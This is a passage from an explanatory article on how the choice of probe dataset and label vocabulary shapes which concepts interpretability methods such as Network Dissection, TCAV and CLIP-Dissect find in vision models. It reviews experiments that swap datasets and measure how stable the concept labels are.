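# How the choice of probe dataset shapes which visual concepts appear present and shared

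## What is a concept probe dataset, and how does it decide that a concept is present?

A concept probe dataset is a collection of images, usually labeled, that researchers run through an already trained vision model to find out what the model's parts respond to. The model might be a classifier that identifies a photograph as a "bedroom". It contains millions of learned numbers without names, so nobody can tell from them whether the answer depended on beds, lamps or a certain kind of wallpaper. Researchers therefore give the model images whose contents people have already marked, and look for parts that become active where the marks are.

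Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, point out that a probe dataset is typically not the model's own training data, and that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely because they come with concept labels. This choice matters because a finding like "this network has a dog detector" depends on the pictures, the words people attached to them and the arithmetic used to compare the two, as well as on the model.

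### The basic terms

A concept, in this literature, is a visual property that a person can name, such as red, striped, wheel, dog or kitchen.

Most of the early work studied convolutional networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, and each filter produces one number at every position of a coarse grid over the image. Each filter is one unit, and its grid of numbers for a given image is its activation map. For *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet (an image classifier from 2012) whose fifth layer has 256 units, each with a 13 by 13 activation map. If one of those units responds to wheels, its map for a photograph of a parked car has high numbers in the few cells over the wheels and low numbers elsewhere.

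A concept can be spread across many units in a layer. The activations of all the layer's units for an image form a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one axis per unit. To get a concept vector for "bed", a researcher collects images with and without beds and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups of points. The concept vector is the direction from the images without beds to the images with them.

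Fitting that vector requires labels, but training a sparse autoencoder does not. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. One feature might be active only on photographs of striped cloth. Someone has to look at the photographs to find that out, so the choice of images still affects how the feature is named.

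A similarity matrix leaves single units and directions aside and records how alike a model finds each pair of images in a fixed set. Two photographs of bananas might get 0.9, a banana and a lorry 0.1. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compute the entry for images $i$ and $j$ as

$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

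where $z_i$ is the model's list of activations for image $i$ and $\sigma$ is a scale that they choose for each model. The entry is 1 when the model treats two images identically and falls towards 0 as their activations move apart. They built one such matrix for each of 162 vision models over the same 22,248 photographs of objects. The models differ in size and design, but the tables all have the same shape, which makes them easy to compare.

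Universality is the degree to which the same concept or feature recurs across separately trained models. If ten such models each contain a unit for wheels, the wheel may be a universal concept.

### Broden

According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, the most common probe dataset is Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled it in *Network Dissection* from five existing collections: ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. A program added colour labels by assigning one of eleven common colour names to every pixel. Most of the other labels are also assigned to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

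| Kind of concept | Average image samples per class | Number of classes | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 59,250 | 11 | A program |
| Materials | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Parts | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Objects | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Textures | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Scenes | 38 | 468 | ADE |

The number of images per concept varies widely between Broden's categories. An average colour appears in more than 1,500 times as many images as an average scene, and a concept needed only ten samples to be included. Broden therefore tests for "red" with tens of thousands of images but for a particular kind of room with only a few dozen.

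The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, but *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same method, gives a total of 1,197. Neither paper's description of Broden explains the difference, but it is probably because some words belong to more than one category. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released allows a label to have pixels in several categories, and its primary category is the one where it covers the most area. A word such as "door", which can name an object in a room or a part of a car, would then count twice in the table and once in the total.

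Merging five collections also meant editing their labels. Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym, ignored 29 synonyms that they considered too general (such as "machine" for "car"), and dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". A black pixel that Pascal-Part describes as "left front cat leg" therefore carries three labels in Broden: "cat", "leg" and "black". This level of detail limits the possible findings, so a unit that responds only to left legs can at best be labeled "leg".

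### How Network Dissection scores a unit

Network Dissection treats each unit as a crude tool for outlining some concept in a picture, and checks how well the outlines fit. The method involves no training.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and store the activation map of every unit.
2. For each unit, pool the activations from all positions in all images and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceed.
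3. Enlarge each activation map to the resolution of the labels, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation, and mark every pixel that reaches the threshold as active.
4. For every pairing of a unit with a concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the active region and the labelled region overlap, divided by the area they cover together.
5. Count the unit as a detector of the concept if the IoU is above 0.04.
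6. If a unit passes for several concepts, keep the one with the highest IoU.
7. Count the distinct concepts that have at least one detector in the layer. Twelve dog units add one to this count, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors.

In symbols, for unit $k$ and concept $c$,

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the set of active pixels in image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels that carry the label $c$, and the bars count pixels. The totals run over many images before the division, so the result is a single score for the whole dataset and does not average one score per picture. The sum also leaves some images out. Because an OpenSurfaces picture may have material labels and no object labels, a dog in it would go unmarked, and a perfectly good dog unit would lose points there. To avoid this, the sum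 for "dog" includes only images with at least one object label. One consequence is that the scores for "dog" and for "marble" can come from largely different pictures, even for the same unit.

A made-up case shows the arithmetic. Take ten images of 100 by 100 pixels, all with labels for objects, parts and colours. That makes 100,000 pixels, and a unit is active on about 500 of them, since the threshold guarantees 0.5%. Suppose the overlaps come out like this:

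| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the 500 active pixels | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2,000 | 300 | 2,200 | 0.136 |
| collar | 50 | 40 | 510 | 0.078 |
| brown | 12,000 | 450 | 12,050 | 0.037 |

The unit is labeled a dog detector. "Collar" also passes, but its score is lower than that of "dog". "Brown" fails, even though 90% of the unit's active pixels are brown, because the ten images also contain a lot of brown where the unit is inactive.

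The last row points to a limit that follows from the 0.5% rule and the 0.04 cut-off together. If a concept covers a share $q$ of the pixels, and $q$ is larger than 0.5%, the best possible unit has all its active pixels inside the concept and still scores only $0.005/q$. At $q$ = 12.5% that ceiling drops to 0.04, so nothing more widespread can ever have a detector. Small concepts run into the same wall from the other side, once they cover less than 0.02% of the pixels. In Broden, eleven colour names divide every pixel between them, which gives the average colour about 9% of the area and a ceiling of roughly 0.055. A flawless detector for it would only just pass. (These figures are approximate. Enlarging the maps shifts the active share a little, and for categories with labels on only some of the images the share can differ more.)

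"Active" is relative to the probe images. Whatever the images show, every unit exceeds its own threshold at 0.5% of positions, even units in the untrained network with random weights that Bau and colleagues tested for comparison. If the probe images contain no wheels, a wheel unit will still have a top 0.5%, located on whatever activates it most.

Zhou and colleagues report that using a cut-off other than 0.04 changes how many units count as detectors in all the networks but leaves the order of the networks stable. This supports comparisons between networks more than absolute claims such as "this layer detects 60 concepts". They ranked five architectures by number of unique detectors, with ResNet at the top and AlexNet at the bottom. They also found that networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise single objects. Their explanation is that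 scenes consist of many objects, so a scene classifier benefits from having many object detectors. This seems plausible, but Broden takes much of its vocabulary from ADE's scenes and the things in them, and we cannot tell from the count alone how much of the lead comes from that.

### Concepts that the labels lack

Bau and colleagues warn that Network Dissection "works only as well as the underlying data set". A unit may match a concept that any person would recognise, but if Broden has no label for that concept, the unit scores badly and looks uninterpretable. They saw something like this in the first layer of AlexNet, where human raters judged that Broden's colours and textures accurately described only a minority of the units that people could interpret.

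*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a feature that a probe dataset could miss. Some neurons in InceptionV1, another image classifier, are "high-low frequency detectors", which respond when one side of their field of view has fine detail and the other side is smooth, as happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this feature and were at first confused by it, so people writing a list of concepts in advance would probably not include it. It also has no obvious place among scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours.

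If a dataset has no label that fits a unit well, the unit can also get a wrong name instead of a low score. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in AlexNet's fourth layer that a human annotator described as "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk". The unit does respond to crosswalks, because their painted stripes are horizontal lines, so its score for that label was real. But a reader who sees only the list of detectors would conclude that the network has learned something about roads.

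### Where the universality claim came from

The idea that separate networks learn the same features slightly predates Network Dissection. Li and colleagues trained four networks of nearly the AlexNet design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their random starting values, and all four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. To test whether they had also learned the same features, the researchers ran them on ImageNet's validation images and measured how strongly the activations of each unit in one network correlated with those of each unit in the same layer of another.

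They then matched each unit with the most correlated unit in the other network. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some features had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no counterpart in any single unit. Agreement was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. Li and colleagues called the learning of similar features "convergent learning", and reported a shared core of features along with some rare ones that only one network had learned.

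Olah and colleagues turned this into a much bolder claim, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Universality was one of three propositions about neural networks that they presented as speculative. They showed curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four architectures, and reported having seen similar low-level features in models trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule.

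They also saw a weakness in the correlation evidence. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies can correlate highly even though they are different features. If nearly all the fur in the probe set is on dogs, the two detectors respond to the same images, and a network with one detector appears to share a feature with a network that has the other. Adding enough images of bears, rugs and winter coats lowers the correlation.

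More recent work measures universality on a scale. Mahner and colleagues break each model's similarity matrix down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every image a loading of zero or more, so that one of them might have high loadings for pictures of food and almost none for anything else. For any two models they match the dimensions one to one, compare the loadings of each matched pair by squared cosine similarity (1 when the loadings are proportional, 0 when no image has a loading in both), and average over all the other models:

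$$\text{universality}(m,k) = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} \cos^2\left(w_{m,k},\, w_{m',\pi^*(k)}\right)$$

Here $w_{m,k}$ is the list of loadings for dimension $k$ of model $m$, $\pi^*(k)$ is the matching dimension in the other model $m'$, and $M$ is the number of models. Because loadings are never negative, even unrelated dimensions agree somewhat. A correction based on shuffling the order of the images removes this chance agreement. After the correction, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and values near 1 mean that the dimension recurs in nearly every model.

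### Present, coherent, shared

Researchers use probe datasets to conclude that a concept is present in a model, that a feature is coherent, or that models share a feature. Any of these conclusions can hold without the others. High-low frequency detectors are shared across architectures, but they would probably not count as present under Broden's labels. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. On a probe dataset with many cats and few cars, it could pass as a cat detector, although it responds to more than one concept.

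Network Dissection tests whether a concept is present in a network, and the result does depend on the network. Using the same Broden images that revealed colour detectors in other networks, Zhou and colleagues found almost none in a network trained on colourless images. But the invented dog detector can stop counting as one without any change to the network. If we delete "dog" from the labels, the unit becomes a collar detector, and if we raise the cut-off to 0.15, it no longer counts as detecting anything. We could also replace the ten images with close-ups in which dogs fill 20,000 of the 100,000 pixels. The unit is still active on about 500 pixels, so even if all of them lie on dogs, the IoU is 500/20,000, or 0.025, which is below the original cut-off. With real data, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many units were labelled with different concepts when they swapped one part of Broden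 for another.

People usually judge whether a feature is coherent by looking at the images that activate it most. Those images all come from the probe dataset, so if every dog in it stands on grass, a dog unit and a grass unit may have nearly the same top images. The judgment also depends on how many images people see and what they are asked. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images with highlighted patches and asked whether a given phrase described most of the patches. Mahner and colleagues showed 64 images and had raters label what they had in common as an object or concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. If a feature's top 15 images all show bicycles and the next 49 show bicycles, fences and spectacles, raters who see only the first 15 would find it coherent, while those who see all 64 might choose "appearance" or "neither".

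Researchers can test whether two models share a concept without labels, by correlating their units' activations. They need names only to say what the models have in common. If they instead match units because both are called "dog", the result depends on how the units were named. The result also depends on the matching rule. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five. Strict one-to-one pairing would then match the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one, making it appear unique to its network even though both networks represent faces. A universality score also depends on which models are compared, as Mahner and colleagues say of theirs. They also note that features that vary little across the images contribute little to a similarity matrix. Two models that handle fog very differently can therefore look alike on photographs taken in clear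 weather.

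## How much do the detected concepts change when the probe dataset is swapped?

Researchers can test how much a result depends on the images by changing the probe dataset while keeping the network and the method fixed. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with a ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into the 365 scene classes of Places365. They probed it once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both datasets come from Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. They split each dataset at random, using 60% of the images to fit explanations, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing.

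ADE20k consists largely of whole scenes, such as rooms and streets. Pascal comes from a competition in recognising twenty kinds of object, including buses, horses, bottles and television screens, so those objects appear often. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of the ADE20k images (about 100). Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show the full bedroom.

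### Explanations of whole classes

Ramaswamy and colleagues first used a simple method that explains a class such as "bedroom". For every probe image, it takes the list of labelled concepts that are present and fits a logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from this list. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so that only a few concepts remain. These are some of the concepts with the largest weights:

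| Scene class | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

In eight of the ten randomly chosen classes reported, the two lists share exactly one concept, and in the other two they share none.

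A missing word can't explain all of this. Pascal's vocabulary must include "grandstand", because the word appears in the Pascal explanation of the car showroom class. The regression didn't use it for the hockey arena, probably because Pascal has few pictures of hockey arenas with visible stands.

Some of the change may come from the regression itself. If grandstands and scoreboards nearly always appear together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small difference in the data can determine which one is kept. A short list of top concepts can therefore look very different even if the network behaves much the same on both sets of images.

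### Labels of single units

The researchers also ran Network Dissection on the network's second-to-last layer, once with each dataset, and compared the labels of 123 units that passed the 0.04 threshold both times. The count of units with very different labels is 60 in the paper's main text and 69 in the supplement. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the higher figure is easier to check because the supplement lists all 69 units. The line between "similar" and "very different" is also a matter of judgment. Ramaswamy and colleagues classify a change from "car" to "bus" as very different, but a change from "runway" to "airplane" as similar.

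Of the 123 units in the full table, 24 keep exactly the same label and 30 get a related one. Eight of those 30 changes are between synonyms, such as "autobus" and "bus" or "plane" and "airplane". Broden merges synonyms, so the experiment probably used the two datasets' own vocabularies. Of the 69 units with very different labels, 54 get a Pascal label from the competition's twenty object categories. It seems that a unit without a good match in Pascal usually gets the name of something often photographed for Pascal.

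The swap also changes how many concepts the network seems to have. The same 123 units get 57 different labels with ADE20k and 45 with Pascal. Seven units count as pool-table detectors with ADE20k, but with Pascal they count as detectors of airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and television screens. In Network Dissection's count of unique detectors, those seven units contribute one concept with ADE20k and up to seven with Pascal.

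Even these figures leave out part of the effect, because the table covers only those of the layer's 512 units that passed with both datasets. A unit that passes with Pascal but fails with ADE20k doesn't appear, although this kind of change determines whether a concept counts as present.

### Why the labels change

Ten units with five different ADE20k labels all become "tvmonitor" detectors with Pascal. The scores below are IoU values from the supplement.

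| ADE20k label | Units | Its score on ADE20k | Its score on Pascal | Score of "tvmonitor" on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer | 3 | 0.044 to 0.079 | not reported | 0.074 to 0.251 |
| seat | 3 | 0.044 to 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.045 to 0.074 |
| bed | 2 | 0.061 and 0.127 | 0.016 and 0.027 | 0.054 and 0.063 |
| desk | 1 | 0.104 | 0.0 | 0.085 |
| pool table | 1 | 0.193 | 0.006 | 0.086 |

The three computer units probably respond to screens whichever dataset is used, and each dataset has its own word for a thing with a screen. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore don't count these units' labels among the very different ones.

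For the seat and desk units, the old label scores zero on Pascal. Either Pascal has no such label, or its few labelled examples don't activate the units. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, but in both cases the unit needs a different label.

Beds are harder to explain, because "bed" is a label in both datasets and one other unit is a bed detector in both. A possible reason is that the scenes differ. If a unit responds to something that surrounds the bed in pictures of whole rooms, such as a headboard or a large rectangle of fabric, "bed" will fit it well in ADE20k and badly in Pascal's close-ups of sleeping dogs.

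The pool-table unit probably shows the effect of Network Dissection's relative threshold, which counts a unit as "active" wherever its activation is in its own top 0.5% on the current probe images. Suppose a unit's activation is about 10 on pool tables, 3 on screens and below 1 on everything else. If the probe images include many pool tables, the threshold might be 8, and only pool tables exceed it. If we remove the pool tables, the threshold falls to perhaps 2.5, so screens exceed it. Network Dissection then labels the unit a screen detector, even though it still responds to screens less than a third as strongly as to pool tables.

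We can't tell from the published scores whether this happened, since IoU doesn't measure how strong the activations are. We could test this by keeping the ADE20k threshold when probing with Pascal. If hardly any Pascal pixels exceeded it, "tvmonitor" would only describe the unit's next-best response.

Base rates can also change a score when the label stays the same. All five units labeled "plane" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal more than double their IoU with Pascal, and one rises from 0.045 to 0.235. This is probably partly because the 0.5% rule caps the scores of concepts that cover few pixels. If planes cover only 0.05% of the pixels, even a perfect plane detector can't score above 0.1, while at 0.5% it could reach 1. A unit that scores 0.045 barely counts as a detector, and slightly fewer or smaller planes in ADE20k would have removed it from the list.

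### Could the units simply have several meanings?

Some units respond to more than one thing, like the neuron for cat faces and car fronts that Olah and colleagues described. If each dataset brings out a different meaning, both labels could be right. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored both labels on both datasets for each of the 69 units. Only 7 units had both labels above 0.04 on the same dataset, including one that scored 0.052 for water and 0.080 for birds on Pascal. The researchers concluded that units with several meanings don't explain the result.

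This check seems weaker than they suggest. Eighteen of the 69 units become detectors of buses, airplanes or trains with Pascal, and for all eighteen the new label scores exactly 0.0 on ADE20k. But ADE20k labels these objects "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train". If the labels "bus", "airplane" and "train" don't exist in ADE20k, they have to score zero on it, whatever the unit responds to.

The check can also miss a unit whose two meanings rarely appear in the same dataset. For example, a unit that responds to any flat, evenly lit rectangle might look like a pool-table unit in ADE20k and a screen unit in Pascal, and fail the check in both. So the result only rules out that most of these units have two meanings both visible in one dataset under the given labels.

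### Concept vectors

The third method was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which looks for a concept in a whole layer instead of in one unit. For each of 32 concepts with a base rate above 1%, the researchers fitted one concept vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal, then compared their directions using cosine similarity. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

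The vectors detected their concepts well within their own datasets, with an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal. (The AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing would give 50%.) Yet the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, almost at right angles. The paper's text gives an average cosine of 0.078, but its table gives 0.087, which agrees with the 32 values in the supplement. The highest cosine was 0.267, for "ceiling". The vectors for "sofa" had AUCs of 95.9% and 91.2%, but their cosine was -0.009.

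A low cosine between the two sofa vectors doesn't necessarily mean that the network has two unrelated concepts of a sofa. Suppose two units are always active together whenever a sofa is in view. A vector that uses only the first unit and a vector that uses only the second would separate the images equally well, yet be at right angles to each other. A layer with 512 units leaves a lot of room for this. Using the ADE20k vector to find sofas in Pascal would better test whether the two vectors pick out the same concept. The paper's AUCs don't test this because they measure each vector on its own dataset.

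The cosines are a reason not to treat a concept vector as the only direction for a concept in a network. Someone who compares two networks by their "sofa" vectors should first know how much two "sofa" vectors from the same network differ.

### How much would change without a swap?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method on a single model, which they name as a limitation. For Network Dissection and TCAV, that model was the scene classifier, probed with two datasets. They also did not compare two random samples of the same dataset as a control. If the detected concepts also differed for about half the units in that comparison, the difference between ADE20k and Pascal would matter much less.

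Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran something close to this control. They drew 100 new probe datasets from Broden by sampling images at random with replacement, so each was the same size as the original but repeated some images and left out others. They labelled the units again with each dataset and recorded how often a unit's most frequent label came up. They did this for both Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that doesn't need labelled images.

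| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 27.8% | 53.7% |

For ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels are moderately stable across samples. If the top label comes up in 79.2% of the samples on average, two samples should disagree on at most about 37% of the units. When ADE20k was swapped for Pascal, 99 of the 123 units (80%) got a different word, or 74% if the eight pure synonyms aren't counted as changes. This comparison is rough, because the networks differ and Broden is larger than either of its parts. Still, the gap is wide enough that the change of source probably had a large effect beyond chance.

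For ConvNeXt, on the other hand, another random draw from the same pictures would probably change the label Network Dissection gives a unit. Covering 90% of the samples takes about seven different labels per unit on average, compared with about two for ResNet-50. Yan and colleagues don't explain why ConvNeXt's labels are so much less stable. Their transformer result also depends on activation maps they had to build from image patches, since a transformer has none of the usual kind.

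They also work out how far a score can be off because of the limited number of images. For IoU, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\left|\widehat{\text{IoU}} - \text{IoU}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\widehat{\text{IoU}}$ is the score on the probe dataset, IoU is the score on unlimited images of the same kind, and $n$ is the number of samples in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. To cover a whole list of concepts at once, $\delta$ has to be divided by the length of the list. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, $n$ = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.073, which is larger than the 0.04 that makes a unit a detector. This is a worst-case figure that treats every image as one sample, and actual errors are usually smaller. But it does show why a long list of concepts and a modest number of relevant images make for unstable labels.

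The formula assumes that the probe images are random draws from the distribution we care about, so its guarantee applies to more images of the same kind but not to replacing ADE20k with Pascal. The resampling experiment has the same limit. If Broden has no picture of what a unit responds to most strongly, none of the 100 samples has one either, and the unit can get the same wrong label every time.

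### Swaps where the right label is known

Hidden units have no known correct labels, so when a unit's label changes with the probe dataset, the change doesn't show which label is better. Units in a classifier's final layer do have known correct labels, because the "sea lion" output, for example, is supposed to respond to sea lions. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used these labels to compare probe datasets.

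Their method relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which can rate how well any phrase fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect works in three steps:

1. Let CLIP rate every probe image against every word on a list.
2. Record the average activation of the unit on every image.
3. Choose the word whose ratings best fit the images that activate the unit most.

The list of words and the set of images are separate, so a researcher can change one and keep the other. This is a cleaner comparison than swapping ADE20k for Pascal, where both changed together.

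Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the 1,000 class names as the word list. The labels were exactly right for 95.0% of the units with ImageNet's validation images, 70.5% with Broden's images, and 46.2% with images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories. The network, method and word list stayed the same, so changing the images alone lowered accuracy by up to 48.8 percentage points. Some of the loss with CIFAR-100 may be due to its low resolution (32 by 32 pixels) rather than its subjects.

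ImageNet images performed best under all four scoring rules tested, but the order of CIFAR-100 and Broden depended on the rule. Under plain cosine similarity, the weakest rule, CIFAR-100 (8.5%) did slightly better than Broden (5.7%).

They also tested the method with other word lists and measured how close in meaning each label was to the class name, with 1 as a perfect match. With ImageNet's images and Broden's words, the average was 0.42. Replacing Broden's words with 20,000 common English words raised it to 0.53. Keeping those 20,000 words and replacing ImageNet's images with Broden's lowered it to 0.39. In this case, changing the images affected the average about as much as changing the words.

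A unit's weaker responses can carry information about what it prefers, at least in the final layer, where training has shaped each unit around one class. It is less clear whether this holds for hidden units. CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, yet with its images CLIP-Dissect found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified the units for two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept absent from the probe images has an IoU of zero.

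The answer key also shows that Network Dissection is often wrong even with a single probe dataset. Oikarinen and Weng used Broden to label the output units of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, the same kind of network that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied. They tested only the 267 classes whose names are in Broden's vocabulary. Network Dissection labelled 43.8% of these units correctly, compared with 58.1% for CLIP-Dissect using the same images and words. If a method is wrong more than half the time under favourable conditions, its labels from two probe datasets will often disagree simply because at least one of them is wrong.

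### When the concept images share something else

A set of images can also mislead when its pictures share something besides the concept. Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) encountered this in *CoProNN* when they tried to use Broden's images for "striped", "dotted" and "chequered" to explain how a ResNet-50 classifies cheetahs, garter snakes, tigers, mud turtles and zebras. The CoProNN method checks which concept's images are closest to a given photograph in the network's activation space. It identified "striped" as the dominant concept for all five animals, including the cheetah.

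The "striped" images in Broden showed tigers, fish and other animals, while the "dotted" and "chequered" ones showed clothing and materials or were computer drawings. A photograph of a cheetah is probably closer to a photograph of a tiger than to one of a polka-dot shirt because cheetahs and tigers are both animals, and the stripes may contribute little to the similarity.

They then used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make new pictures from the same concept names, and compared the reported concepts with the ones a person would expect (1 is a perfect match). CoProNN's score rose from 0.23 to 0.77 for the turtle, which should be chequered, and from 0.33 to 0.66 for the snake. Its score for the cheetah stayed low, moving from 0.12 to 0.17, and its score for the tiger fell from 0.997 to 0.72. TCAV instead improved most on the cheetah, from 0.42 to 0.88. The new images changed the explanations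 from both methods but did not consistently improve them.

All of CoProNN's scores exceeded 0.9 when the researchers wrote a tailored description for each animal, such as "animal with yellow fur and black dots". This is weaker evidence about the effect of probe images, because the wording changed too, and that phrase nearly describes a cheetah.

### Choosing a suitable probe dataset

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, and the ImageNet results from CLIP-Dissect support this. They also propose a way to measure how suitable a dataset is. They record the model's predictions on the probe images, then replace its final layer with a new one trained on the same images to reproduce those predictions, and check how often it succeeds.

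The retrained final layer could match every prediction, since the original layer computes them from the same activations. Any mismatch must therefore come from the retraining, most obviously from probe images that don't contain enough information to recover what the original layer does. The new layer matched 63.7% of the scene classifier's predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier probed with test images from its own dataset, the new layer matched 89.3%.

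The researchers call this a strict upper bound on how much of the model a concept-based explanation can capture with a given dataset. They reason that the explanation should do worse than the new layer because it can use only the labelled concepts, while the layer can use all of the network's activations. "Strict" seems too strong, because human labels can contain information that the activations lack, and a small set of good labels may be easier to learn from than 512 activations.

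They take the gap between 63.7% and 75.7% as a sign that ADE20k is somewhat more similar to Places365 than Pascal is. Dataset size could also explain the gap. With 60% of the images used for training, ADE20k provides about 32 images for each of the 365 classes, and Pascal about 17. Repeating the test with 10,103 images from ADE20k, to match Pascal, would show how much of the gap remains.

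## How does the detail of the labels decide which concepts are found?

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label from Broden's list. It can miss a concept that covers too much or too little of the images, or when no single label matches the breadth of what the unit responds to.

### How much of the images a concept can cover

Network Dissection's limits of 0.02% and 12.5% apply to a unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels, and they change with the active share. If a unit is active on a share $a$ and a concept covers a share $q$, the overlap is at most the smaller of the two and the union at least the larger, so

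$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a, q)}{\max(a, q)}$$

The score can exceed 0.04 only if $q$ is between $0.04a$ and $25a$. Bau and colleagues don't give this range, but it follows from their cut-off.

| Active share of the pixels | Smallest concept that can pass | Largest concept that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% (Network Dissection) | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 0.2% | no limit |
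| 20% | 0.8% | no limit |

Broden's eleven colours each cover about 9% of the pixels on average, but grey, brown and black are probably more common in photographs than pink or purple. If those three common colours covered 20% each, no unit could score above 0.025 for any of them, however well the network recognised them. The other eight would average 5% each, and a unit could score up to 0.1 for a colour with that coverage. A list of colour detectors may therefore favour rare colours simply because they cover fewer pixels.

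In practice the limits are looser, mainly because Network Dissection scores each concept only on images with labels of its category, while the 0.5% of positions where a unit counts as active is measured over all of Broden. The 47 textures have about 6,600 images in total, roughly a tenth of the dataset. If all of a unit's active positions were in those images, about 5% of the positions there would be active, and no texture would be too widespread to pass.

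A unit that responds to stripes can also score low for "striped" if it is mostly active on street scenes, where stripes aren't labeled. Its active regions might cover only 0.1% of the texture images, while an average texture covers about 2.1%, so the unit could score at most 0.047. This may be why AlexNet's "horizontal lines" unit got the label "crosswalk", since crosswalks are labeled in the street scenes.

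Whole-image labels are also hard for a unit to match, because every pixel of a kitchen photograph counts as "kitchen". A unit that recognised every kitchen by its cooker, and was active over 3% of each picture, could score at most 0.03. Yet in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that, with ADE20k, most of Network Dissection's labels for the last layer of a ResNet18 were scenes. The network was trained to tell scenes apart, which probably outweighs the difficulty.

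They also ran the method with Pascal, which in their experiment had labels for colours, objects and parts but none for scenes. The average IoU was 0.05 with both datasets. A researcher who saw only that average would not notice that scenes, the most common type of answer with the other dataset, were no longer available.

### Units that are broader than a word

Zhou and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both horses and dogs. Network Dissection can label it only as one or the other. A unit that perfectly detects $n$ equally common kinds of thing can score at most $1/n$ for any one of them. With 25 or more kinds, the unit does not count as a detector, even if "animal" would describe it perfectly.

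Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single word with a logical formula. Their method builds the formula step by step:

1. Score every concept on its own, as Network Dissection does, and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these to every other concept using AND, OR or NOT.
3. Keep the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeat until they reach a set length.

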